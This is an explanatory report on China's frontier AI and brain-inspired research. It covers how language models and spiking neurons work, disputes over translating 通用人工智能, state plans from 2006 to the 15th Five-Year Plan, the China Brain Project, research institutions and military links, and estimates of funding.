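# What is publicly known about China's frontier AI and brain-inspired research

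## What are frontier AI and brain-inspired AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all of them are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text, then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. American companies build the strongest ones, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build their closest rivals. Brain-inspired AI is a looser term for attempts to copy some feature of the brain's structure or signalling in software or machines, usually in the hope of using less electricity and data. China's government pays for work on spiking neural networks, brain-like chips, maps of the brain, devices that link brains to computers, and AI that learns through a robot's body.

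### Training a language model

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by an adjustable "weight", adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Training adjusts these weights. In the main stage, pre-training, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in real text, and an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

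Most of these models use a design called the transformer. Its central step is attention, in which the model works out how much each earlier token matters to the current one. Full attention compares every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. According to *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences about a partly spiking language model, the summary has limited room, and models that rely on it are often worse at retrieving exact details from long documents.

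A freshly pre-trained model only continues text. Developers make it useful in post-training, where they show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, and developers have used this to train "reasoning" models that write out long intermediate steps before answering. Distillation is a cheaper method that trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It can spread a capability quickly, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs a better model to copy. Some developers, including several Chinese ones, then release their finished models as "open-weight", meaning that they publish the weights so anyone can download, run and alter the model.

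For about a decade, the most dependable way to get a better model was to train a bigger one on more data with more computing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of all training computing, and more of it reliably produced more capability. The link is weaker now that post-training, machine-generated data and distillation contribute more to capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need around six times less training computing to reach the same capability, or 36 times less over two years. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, but a company with a small fraction of its rival's computing can still eventually reach the rival's present level if it keeps up with improvements in methods.

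### What 类脑 covers

The Chinese word for "brain-inspired" is 类脑 (lèinǎo), literally "brain-like". Most of what English readers know about the Chinese programmes comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its report *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) identifies three levels of meaning in the term. In the loosest sense, all AI is brain-inspired, because the idea of intelligence came from the brain. The "weak" sense covers programs that reproduce some mental skill, such as intuitive reasoning, whether or not they work as neurons do. The "strong" sense covers only work that describes brain processes mathematically and runs that description on a computer.

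The loosest sense has some basis, since ordinary deep learning also began with ideas from neuroscience, which is why engineers still call its units neurons. Zhang Xu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads the Chinese Neuroscience Society, says in a recent interview that AI absorbed basic findings about the brain in the 1950s and 1960s, and then advanced mainly through internet data, mathematics and computing power (冀 (2026), *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户*). Zhang defines 类脑智能, brain-inspired intelligence, in engineering terms as frameworks, algorithms and computing systems that borrow the working principles of the brain's networks.

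In practice the Chinese label takes in four kinds of work that have little in common from day to day:

- Algorithms, above all spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses in place of continuous numbers.
- Neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips that run such networks. Many of them put memory and computing in the same place, because ordinary computers spend a good deal of energy moving data between the two.
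- Brain mapping and simulation. Researchers slice and stain brain tissue, photograph it under electron microscopes and use AI to trace the wiring. For years the only complete map was that of a roundworm with 302 neurons; a human brain has about 86 billion.
- Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the nervous system or send signals into it. Electrodes inside the skull give better signals but carry a risk of infection and bleeding, while electrodes on the scalp are safer and much less precise.

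Zhang presents these as connected steps, from research on perception, through the coding and decoding of brain signals, to algorithms, chips and whole computers. That is a reasonable research programme, but progress at one step does not prove progress at the next. For example, helping a paralysed patient move a cursor by thought takes good medicine and good signal processing, but it does not make language models cheaper. Hannas and colleagues expected scientists to reproduce the brain's features slowly and piecemeal.

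The breadth of the label also makes it hard to total Chinese "brain and AI" firms or budgets. Zhang lists Cambricon, which designs processors for conventional deep learning, and United Imaging, which makes medical scanners, among the early successes of the industry that combines brain science and AI. Zhang says clearly brain-inspired companies mostly appeared after 2020. Any total therefore depends on whether it includes companies like Cambricon.

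Embodied AI (具身智能), which overlaps with this group, is AI that senses and acts through a robot, vehicle or simulated body and learns from the results. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes it as an alternative route to general AI that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring. Zhang hopes that brain-inspired computing will one day run the robots, but neither technology requires the other, since a robot can also run on an ordinary transformer and a spiking network can work without a body.

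### The spiking neuron

In 1907 the French physiologist Louis Lapicque applied current to the nerve of a frog's leg and timed how long the leg took to twitch. Lapicque concluded that a nerve cell behaves roughly like a simple electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, start from that experiment and derive the unit that most spiking networks use today, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its state is a single number, the membrane potential U, which changes at each time step by the rule

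U(t) = β · U(t − 1) + I(t) − θ · S(t − 1)

Here I is the weighted input, β is the share of the old potential that remains after the leak, and θ is the threshold. The output S is 1 (a spike) if U has gone above θ and 0 otherwise. The last term subtracts θ from the potential after a spike, so that it starts building up again. With β = 0.9, θ = 1 and a constant input of 0.4, the neuron behaves as follows.

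| Step | Left after the leak | Input | Reset | Potential | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | no |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.76 | no |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.084 | yes |
| 4 | 0.976 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.376 | no |
| 5 | 0.338 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.738 | no |
| 6 | 0.664 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.064 | yes |

A steady input therefore becomes one pulse every three steps, and a stronger input would produce pulses more often. Because of the leak, the potential of a neuron that never fired would level off at I/(1 − β), which here is ten times the input. An input of 0.1 or less therefore never pushes it past the threshold, however long it lasts. With a decay of 0.5, the limit drops to twice the input, so even an input of 0.4 produces no pulses.

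Spiking networks could save energy because inputs that don't fire require no work. An ordinary unit with 1,000 inputs performs 1,000 multiplications and additions every time it runs. In a spiking network, each input is either 0 or 1. The chip can skip the zeros, and for each 1 it only has to read the stored weight and add it. If 50 of the 1,000 inputs fire, the unit needs 50 additions. But a spiking network usually has to run for several time steps to give one answer, and 20 steps at that rate take 1,000 additions. The remaining saving comes from the fact that an addition uses less energy than a multiplication. The hardware also has to be able to sit idle between spikes, as neuromorphic chips can. A graphics processor gets its speed from multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once, including zeros, so most of the advantage disappears there.

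Advocates often cite the brain's low power use. Eshraghian and colleagues put it at 12 to 20 watts and cite an estimate of 190,000 kilowatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A 20-watt brain would take more than a thousand years to use that much energy. Zhang compares 20 watts with 8 megawatts for an artificial system "of the same scale". These comparisons are good evidence that intelligence can run on very little power, but they only weakly support the claim that spikes are the reason, since brains also differ from computers in almost every other way.

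*Analyzing Internal Activity and Robustness of SNNs Across Neuron Parameter Space* (2025) notes that the silence that saves energy also hinders training. The standard training algorithm depends on calculating how the output would change if a weight changed slightly. At step 3 in the table, raising the input from 0.4 to 0.41 lifts the potential from 1.084 to 1.094, but the output stays at exactly 1, which gives the algorithm no direction for adjusting the weight. At the threshold itself, the output jumps and has no slope. Researchers get round this with a "surrogate gradient", keeping the hard threshold when the network runs but substituting a smooth curve when they calculate the adjustments.

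Even with that trick, training is slow. A neuron's potential at each step depends on its previous potential and on whether it has just fired, so a processor must compute the steps in order, whereas a transformer in training handles all the tokens of a passage at once. Pan and colleagues, who want spiking to succeed, say conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training for this reason and because all-or-nothing pulses are too imprecise for stable learning. They simplify the neuron until it trains well on graphics processors, then convert its activity into spikes after training.

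### Translating 通用人工智能

The other troublesome term is 通用人工智能 (tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng), literally "general artificial intelligence". English writers often translate it as AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on most cognitive tasks. The Chinese term can mean that, but it can also mean AI that is merely general-purpose, unlike a program that only recognises faces. The chatbots of 2023 already met this second definition.

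William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the worry is overdone. They told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms "used interchangeably", often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They concluded that both countries have the same ultimate goal in mind. CSET's own publications translate the Chinese term in different ways. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) preferred "general AI" because the Chinese phrase does not necessarily imply human-level intelligence. CSET's translators, in a note to Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, chose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system. The Chinese term and "AGI" could still be interchangeable if Chinese authors also use "AGI" loosely, but then their interchangeability would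 not show that the two countries share a goal.

Much of the argument is about an episode in spring 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for the development of 通用人工智能. An article in the Party newspaper People's Daily later explained the phrase by contrasting it with "specialised" AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* and Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) both treat that article as a sign of the weaker meaning. But the passage Chan quotes also equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises as a person does, so it partly supports each side.

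Company heads are less ambiguous. Chan quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who defines AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and expects superintelligence to follow. Zhu Songchun, founder of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, uses a different standard in the interview with Yuan. He says a general AI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values. A translator who writes "AGI" in a government plan may therefore add an ambition that officials never stated, while "general-purpose AI" would leave out the ambition Wu stated in his speech.

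### Two disputes

Hannas and colleagues complained in 2022 that observers in the United States and Europe had produced almost no data-driven research on China's path to general AI, especially from Chinese-language sources. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 weakened a common belief that the American lead in generative models could not be challenged. The first dispute is whether Western governments and laboratories still understate China's progress. Since a single surprise is not enough evidence, settling this requires comparing what they said at a given date with what independent evaluations of Chinese models found at the time.

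The second dispute is over whether China could gain an advantage from approaches to AI that others have neglected. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warned in January 2025 that Western companies had invested so heavily in language models that they might have few alternatives if the models disappointed, while China was pursuing several approaches. Poor reasoning, one of the weaknesses CSET listed, has since become much less of a problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reasoning systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level later in 2025. Critics still complain about cost and power consumption. For China to gain an advantage, though, a neglected approach would have to do something that language models cannot, or do the same thing far more cheaply, and Chinese groups would have to profit from it before anyone else could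 copy them.

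## What has the Chinese state planned, and who carries it out?

China's government singled out brain science for support nearly ten years before it did the same for AI. In February 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a science plan through 2020 that listed "brain science and cognition" among its eight leading topics for basic research. The 2011 national science plan also listed it. AI first appeared in a notice at this level in July 2015, as one of several technologies that might improve internet businesses. Hannas and colleagues, who traced this sequence in the Chinese texts, think China was probably exploring the overlap of human and artificial intelligence before it valued AI as a separate discipline. A few laboratories certainly were, including one at Shanghai Jiaotong University, which had run a centre for brain-like computing since 2002. But the 2006 plan promised support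 for neuroscience, which a government might well fund for medical reasons alone.

### From neuroscience to the 2017 AI plan

The link with computing became explicit in 2015 and 2016. In September 2015, Beijing's science commission released a research plan with one half linking brain science to medicine and the other linking it to brain-inspired computing. In July 2016, the State Council published its science programme for the 13th Five-Year Plan (2016–2020), which listed "brain science and brain-inspired research" fourth among its major projects. The programme mentioned AI but did not give it a major project of its own. By November, the State Council had included AI among 21 projects for emerging industries, and it wanted to bring neuromorphic chips and intelligent robots to market.

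The New Generation AI Development Plan followed in July 2017 and is still the Chinese AI document that foreigners quote most. It called for China to match the world's advanced level by 2020, make breakthroughs in basic theory and lead in some technologies by 2025, and lead the world in theory, technology and applications by 2030. In the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, the phrase "first-mover advantage" appears in the opening passage, in the same sentence as the goals of building an innovative nation and a global power in science and technology. Hannas and Chang, in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, connect the phrase with a scenario from the AI safety literature, in which a country uses an early lead in AI to improve its AI further until nobody else can compete. But the sentence fits ordinary industrial policy just as well,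 where a country wants to enter a new market early.

Brain-inspired work has a firm place in the 2017 plan, alongside several other approaches. Two of the plan's eight areas of basic theory concern it: brain-like computing and "hybrid" intelligence, which covers keeping people involved in a machine's decisions and linking brains to computers. The planners also wanted energy-efficient brain-like chips. Hannas and Chang counted 27 uses of the character for "brain" and some 20 of the word for "brain-inspired", though the counts presumably overlap because the word contains the character. The plan's hoped-for breakthroughs also include autonomous intelligence and swarm intelligence, in which many simple machines act together. The choice between brain-inspired AI and large language models had not yet arisen, because researchers at Google had published the transformer design behind those models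 only a month earlier.

In January 2018 the National Natural Science Foundation, the main source of state grants for individual scholars, made AI a funding category for the first time. One of the category's seven branches was AI inspired by cognition and neuroscience, which the foundation divided into nine topics, from models of attention and memory to neuromorphic chips. Researchers outside the big programmes could now apply for grants in these topics.

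### The China Brain Project

English-language writers call the 2016 plan's "brain science and brain-inspired research" the China Brain Project. It runs from 2016 to 2030, and its founders describe its design as "one body, two wings" (一体两翼). The body is basic research on how the brain produces cognition. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and the other is brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces. The idea is that a better understanding of neural circuits should help both doctors and engineers.

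Mu-ming Poo, the Shanghai neuroscientist who became the project's best-known advocate, explained its priorities in 2016 in the Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A*. Poo expected macaque monkeys to be the main research animal, because the project was to build on what China already had, including monkeys, large numbers of patients and scientists with the right experience. Poo also wanted to apply existing knowledge before the brain's mechanisms were fully understood, for example to diagnose disease early. Hannas and colleagues quote a description of the project as having "prioritized brain-inspired AI over other approaches". That can only be true of the project's AI work, because neuroscience is the body of the whole project and computing is part of one of its two wings.

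Poo thought the large brain projects all had basically the same ultimate goals. The American BRAIN Initiative, which began in 2013, has concentrated on tools for recording and mapping neural circuits, in the hope that treatments will follow. The European Union's Human Brain Project (2013–2023) set out to simulate the brain on supercomputers, and its engineers also built large neuromorphic machines. Its founders divided their aims into neuroscience, medicine and computing, so China's three-part design was not unusual. The Chinese project differs mainly in its heavy use of monkeys and its emphasis on quickly applying what scientists already know.

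The government approved the project in March 2016, but the science ministry didn't publish the first full call for proposals until September 2021. Judging by scientists' papers from the time, the state seems to have approved the project before settling who would manage it and divide the funds. In July 2016 Poo and two colleagues complained that China lacked overall planning for the field. In February 2017 a group that had consulted more than a hundred experts was still proposing how to run the project. The group wanted a central leading body and better coordination between ministries, between local and national programmes, between military and civilian interests, and between state and company funding. Beijing and Shanghai went ahead and each opened a brain research centre in 2018. Because the national call came so late, most of the brain-inspired results that Chinese groups published before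 2022 probably owe more to other programmes, such as the brain-mapping effort that the Chinese Academy of Sciences began in 2012 and extended to AI in 2015.

### Plans after the arrival of language models

The 14th Five-Year Plan of March 2021 again listed brain science and brain-inspired research fourth, this time among seven frontier fields. After ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for general AI in April 2023, the first such call in any readout of its meetings, according to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. Beijing's city government issued its own measures on 23 May, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023).

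The official English summary by the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) lists 21 of these measures. Nearly all concern computing power, training data, large models, applications and regulation. The eleventh commits the city to looking for new paths to general AI, naming general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. So the city kept other approaches open but put most of its effort into the one that was already working. The summary translates 通用人工智能 as "AGI" even where it promotes the technology for government services, finance and city management, where the city can only have meant general-purpose AI.

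Beijing took up one of the three paths in February 2025 with a plan for embodied AI. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's public consultation text, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, describes embodied AI as an important technical route to general AI. The plan's targets are industrial. According to the trade news site ijiwei, the final version calls for at least 100 key technical breakthroughs, 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products and 100 large-scale uses by 2027, with total production passing 10,000 machines. Companies could meet these targets by selling many capable warehouse robots without anyone learning much about general AI.

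In the summer of 2025, seven bodies issued a national policy on brain-computer interfaces. They included the industry, education and health authorities, the medical products regulator and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025). By 2027 they want electrodes, chips and complete devices that perform at an internationally advanced level, and two or three industrial clusters. By 2030 they want two or three companies with global influence. Science and Technology Daily's *New Policy to Spur BCI Industry* (2025) stresses how such devices could help people with strokes, paralysis or motor neurone disease. CSET's translators point out that the policy also anticipates wearable displays and surveillance.

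Provinces turn a national guideline of this kind into smaller plans. In Fujian's plan for brain-computer interfaces, issued in August 2026, six departments promise at least five innovative small companies by 2027, two provincial research platforms and a joint laboratory with Taiwan (Fujian Department of Science and Technology, *福建省脑机接口科技产业发展行动计划（2026—2030年）*, 2026). They hope for devices for patients and devices that monitor emotion, fatigue and sleep.

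The 15th Five-Year Plan, which according to China Daily (2026) the legislature adopted in March 2026, covers the same technologies up to 2030 but scatters them over several chapters. Euclera's English translation makes it possible to compare the entries:

- Brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI are two of the "industries of the future", in a list with quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G. The Chinese text in Hubei Daily (2026) calls for them to become new points of economic growth (新的经济增长点).
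- For embodied AI, the planners want shared training sites for robots and models that combine a "large brain" with a "small brain". In Chinese robotics the first is the software that plans and the second, literally the cerebellum, is the software that controls movement. The words are a metaphor and imply no neuroscience.
- For brain-computer interfaces, they want new electrodes, dedicated chips, better algorithms for decoding signals, and databases of Chinese language.
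- Brain-inspired AI is in the list of frontier sciences. An entry that deals mostly with cognition and disease ends with the aim to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system".

The last phrase is as ambitious as anything in the earlier plans, but it comes with no description of the system, no test and no date other than the end of the plan. The AI entry in the same list covers chips, software, model design and research into how models reach their decisions, but doesn't mention the brain. A later chapter on algorithms encourages work on agents, embodied intelligence and "pathways towards general AI", and then calls for the coordinated development of large language models. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) interpreted the plan differently. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw AI as its organising idea, and Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI,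 up from six in the previous plan. The writer Johanna Costigan noted that the plan rarely mentions general AI and that the government's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention it at all. That report did mention brain-computer interfaces for the first time, according to Chuncheng Evening News (2026), and the science minister named them, along with integrated circuits and AI, as fields for major national projects.

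The plan opens with twenty headline indicators, each marked as either binding or "anticipatory". None measures the capability of Chinese AI. The closest is an anticipatory target for research spending to grow by more than 7 per cent a year. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and quantum technology. In Euclera's translation, the matching phrase is "unconventional measures", and it introduces a list that includes integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and biomanufacturing, but not AI models or brain-inspired research. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, told DigiChina that the plan had many aspirations but few specifics. One of its vaguer promises could still matter to neglected approaches. The planners want new ways to select and fund "non-consensus" projects,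 meaning those on which expert reviewers disagree, and a larger share of national research grants for original and disruptive work.

### The institutions

Hannas and Chang counted 30 institutes in China that worked mainly on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or brain-computer interfaces. Beijing and Shanghai had the most, and the rest were in more than a dozen other cities. The count dates from around 2020 and leaves out places that work on these subjects as a sideline.

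Two of the most important institutions belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's largest research organisation. The first, the Institute of Automation in Beijing, approaches the brain through computing. In 2015 it opened a centre for brain-inspired intelligence, with groups that model cognition, design algorithms and build robots. Its researchers also used brain scans to make an atlas that divides the human brain into 246 regions by their connections, which is far coarser than a wiring diagram of single cells. The other, the Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology (CEBSIT), approaches the brain through biology. The Academy set it up in Shanghai in 2016 as a consortium of some 80 laboratories in about 20 institutions, and Poo became its director. Its five research areas are neural circuits, brain disease, new tools for studying the brain, brain modelling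 and brain-inspired devices.

The two city centres of 2018 do different work. The Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing coordinates work at the capital's universities and institutes and also develops devices. It made the Beinao-1 implant with NeuCyber NeuroTech, a company that the city government set up. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that the implant could help patients who have lost their speech to communicate. The Shanghai Research Center for Brain Science and Brain-inspired Intelligence is a joint venture of the city and the Academy, and one of its main subjects is computing with artificial neural networks.

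The two Beijing institutes with "AI" in their names are also easy to confuse. The Beijing Academy of AI, founded in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry, trains and releases large models and holds a yearly conference that attracts much of the Chinese field. It also has some interest in the brain. Huang Tiejun, who has led the academy, predicted in a 2019 paper he co-wrote that spiking networks would lead within twenty years to machines built like the brain and far better than it. At the academy's 2023 conference, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, called brain-computer intelligence an important direction for AI (CSIS, *科学技术部党组成员、副部长吴朝晖:脑机智能、人机协同是人工智能的重要发展方向*, 2023). Wu also described ChatGPT as the start of a new industrial revolution, so his remark about brain-computer intelligence hardly amounts to a change of course.

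Zhu Songchun founded the Beijing Institute for General AI in 2020, after returning from a career in the United States, to pursue an alternative to language models. According to an institute brochure, World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), Zhu started special classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021, and the institute and Peking University opened a state key laboratory together in 2023. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual little girl described in the brochure as the world's first general intelligent agent. Beijing's government included Tong Tong in its annual work report, which is good evidence of political backing but little evidence of what the system can do.

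Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou is a large, state-funded laboratory for computing and AI that has worked with Zhejiang University on brain-like computers. In 2024 the lab advertised salaries of 1.5 million yuan (about $207,000) to scientists abroad, with furnished housing and yearly flights to see their families, according to *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push*, an article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation that follows China's military and politics. The article also says the lab "may be connected" to DeepSeek, but that is too tentative to justify treating DeepSeek as part of the state's laboratory system.

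### Military links

Some links between this research and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) are on the public record. Hannas and colleagues report that Beijing's science commission set up the Chinese Institute for Brain Research for a group of partners that includes the PLA's Academy of Military Science. That establishes a formal relationship but doesn't show which projects the military takes part in. A military academy could have a medical interest in brain injury as easily as an interest in weapons.

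Qiyuan Lab in Beijing is the case analysts discuss most. The Jamestown Foundation identifies its head as Liao Xiangke, a PLA major general who also oversees the Tianhe supercomputers at the National University of Defense Technology. The lab's stated mission includes serving national strategy, and it trains doctoral students jointly with the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of seven universities with close ties to the defence industry. Its leadership and university partnership make it reasonable to regard Qiyuan as part of China's defence research.

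The evidence about Qiyuan's work on the brain is thinner. Between June 2022 and February 2025 the lab advertised for neuroimaging specialists, biologists and computer scientists who knew some neuroscience. In March 2025 it advertised for interns to work on brain-computer interfaces and a supervisor for an animal-testing facility. The Jamestown Foundation infers from these notices that Qiyuan "appears to be" the Chinese laboratory most focused on brain-computer interfaces. The notices make it likely that the lab was starting experiments on animals. They don't show how large the effort is, whether it has produced anything or how the army would use it, and a lab with between 1,000 and 2,000 employees can recruit in many fields. Speaking about the lab at a conference in November 2024, Liao named large language models as the priority.

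The Jamestown Foundation also noticed that few people on a Chinese networking site list Qiyuan as their employer, and it suggests that some of the lab's work may be sensitive. That is plausible for a lab led by a general, but the sensitive work may have nothing to do with the brain. Co-authorship is even weaker evidence. A 2021 paper by researchers from Qiyuan, a Tsinghua University laboratory and a centre of the Academy of Military Science shows that they were in contact, but it was about how American national laboratories share and manage their resources.

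## How much money goes to brain-inspired research?

William Hannas of CSET told The Washington Times (2025) that no one knows exactly how much China's research system spends. But Chinese ministries, cities and institutes publish many separate sums, which together give some idea of the scale. Brain-inspired work probably receives less than 1 per cent of funding for Chinese AI, although its share of state research grants is much larger.

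### How the state announces research money

A large national programme usually begins with an application guide (申报指南), in which officials list the research "directions" they want to fund, set targets for each and say how many projects they will support. Many guides also give an estimate of what the central government will contribute (国拨经费概算). Officials make this estimate before anyone has applied, and the winning teams spend the money over several years, so it does not show how much was spent in any one year.

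Outsiders can read only some of these guides. The science ministry let only registered users of a government website read its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), the guide to that year's round of its main AI programme. Others can read it because Peking University's medical school put a copy online.

### The China Brain Project

The most reliable figure for brain research comes from the project's first full call for proposals, *脑科学与类脑研究重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021). The ministry planned to spend 3.148 billion yuan of central government money on 59 research directions. Most projects were to last five years, so that is about 630 million yuan a year.

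Most of that money was for neuroscience and medicine. The guide lists 44 directions, excluding a separate section for young scientists, and only ten concern brain-inspired computing or brain-computer interfaces. Four of the ten are about interfaces, including devices to treat epilepsy and help stroke patients recover. The other six cover two kinds of brain-like chip, spiking networks, reinforcement learning, unmanned vehicles and machine hearing. None is for developing a large language model. The spiking-network team had to come within 2 per cent of a conventional network's performance on at least two tasks while using clearly less power. That is a sensible research target, but it is far from competing with a frontier model.

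The ministry did not say how it would divide the money, but the guide contains enough detail for a rough estimate. It allows for 86 young-scientist projects at up to 5 million yuan each, or 430 million in total. That leaves about 2.7 billion yuan for 53 ordinary projects, an average of 51 million. If every project received the average, the ten directions and the 16 young-scientist projects in the same field would get about 590 million yuan over five years, or 120 million a year. That is 19 per cent of the round. The six computing directions would get about 310 million of it.

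The true split could be quite different, because two of the medical directions require researchers to follow at least 6,000 dementia patients and 20,000 other volunteers for four years, which must cost far more than writing algorithms. Making experimental chips is expensive too.

Much less is public about the 2026 round. The National Natural Science Foundation (2026), which now runs the project, published the call on 6 March. The call lists at least 32 directions, and the foundation will normally fund one project in each, with all of them due to finish by December 2030. The amounts are in an attachment that applicants must log in to read, and NYU Shanghai's *National Science & Technology Major Program on "Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Research"* (2026), an English summary for its staff, omits them. At the 2021 average, 32 projects would cost about 1.6 billion yuan, but the foundation may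 have chosen larger or smaller projects this time. Press reports in 2022 put the project's whole budget for the 2021–2025 plan at 5 billion yuan, or 1 billion a year.

### Other sources of money

The most important unknown is the budget of a separate national project on brain-like chips and the software to run them. The science ministry was taking applications for the project's 2026 round in December 2025, according to a notice from NYU Shanghai, but this notice also gives no amount. The project is much closer to AI than most of the China Brain Project, so even a moderate budget could change the estimate of how much money goes to brain-inspired research.

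Other programmes pay for some brain-inspired work alongside unrelated research. *“生物与信息融合（BT与IT融合）”重点专项2021年度项目申报指南* mostly covers work combining biology and computing, such as storing data in DNA. The science ministry's *“先进计算与新兴软件”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南* includes computers modelled on neurons as one of several new designs. The foundation's grants are far smaller. Its *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* offered 20 to 25 teams about 800,000 yuan each for work on explainable and general AI. The same programme's 2025 guide, NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, covers generative large models as well as brain-inspired ones, according to CSET's translators. The foundation also shares the cost of some brain-computer interface research with a Shanghai company, under its *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金民营企业创新发展联合基金（术理创新）项目指南的通告* (2026).

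The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the finance ministry run a scheme that gives young teams stable funding for difficult basic research. In 2024 they chose Li Guoqi's group at the Institute of Automation, which builds partly spiking language models. Li told 赵 (2026), in *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索*, that the group previously had to look everywhere for projects and scrape money together. The article does not give the size of the grant.

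The table puts these sums together with an institute's budget, a research building and a figure for private investment.

| Date | Funder | Amount (yuan) | Period | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2021 | Science ministry | 3.148 billion | Usually 5 years | China Brain Project; about a fifth of the projects are brain-inspired computing or interfaces |
| 2021 | National key research programme | 670 million | Up to 3 years | Biology and computing, partly brain-inspired |
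| 2022 | National Natural Science Foundation | About 800,000 per small project | 3 years | Explainable and general AI, partly brain-inspired |
| 2023 | Science ministry | 597 million | Not stated | Advanced computing, partly brain-inspired |
| 2024 | Academy of Sciences and finance ministry | Not public | Several years | Young teams, including Li's |
| Nov 2024 (date of page) | Academy of Sciences infrastructure plan | 360.58 million | One-off | Brain-mapping and brain-inspired platform at Huairou, Beijing |
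| Dec 2025 | Science ministry | Not public | Not stated | Brain-like chips and software |
| 2026 | Central government | 268.7 million | 1 year | CEBSIT, the Academy's brain institute in Shanghai; 10 million is for its laboratory of brain cognition and brain-inspired intelligence |
| March 2026 | National Natural Science Foundation | Not public | To Dec 2030 at the latest | China Brain Project, at least 32 directions |
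| June 2026 | The foundation and a Shanghai company | About 2.4 million per project | 4 years | Brain-computer interfaces |
| Sept 2026 | Investors | More than 3 billion | Not stated | Companies in "brain-inspired intelligence" |

### Why adding them up gives too much

These rows overlap, so their sum would mean very little. For example, CEBSIT's *2026年部门预算* gives its total income for 2026 as 683 million yuan, but 220 million of this is left over from earlier years. The institute plans to spend 464 million and expects to carry about 220 million over to 2027. Adding the total incomes for two consecutive years would therefore count the leftover money twice. CEBSIT also intends to compete for China Brain Project grants, and any it wins could appear in both the project's total and CEBSIT's income.

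Local funding is also hard to separate from national funding. Shanghai's brain research centre carries out both national and city projects, according to its *上海市2026年市级单位预算*. Guangdong designed its own brain programme to fit closely with the national one and to prepare local teams for national work, according to *2023年度广东省重点领域研发计划“脑科学与类脑研究”重点专项申报指南*. Guangzhou's form for proposing brain-disease topics, at 10 million yuan a project, has a box to tick if the topic falls under the national project and a warning against simple duplication. That may stop two governments from paying for the same experiment, but an outsider adding up announcements would still have trouble telling which sums overlap.

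Matching funds can inflate a total further. In the science ministry's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), central government offered 534 million yuan for AI research, but many of the projects required at least two yuan from other sources for each yuan of central money, making their full cost at least three times the central grant. Two agricultural tasks required four yuan for each central yuan. The 2026 brain call also invites money from local governments, companies and investors. Applicants may not count government money as a match unless they will use it for the project.

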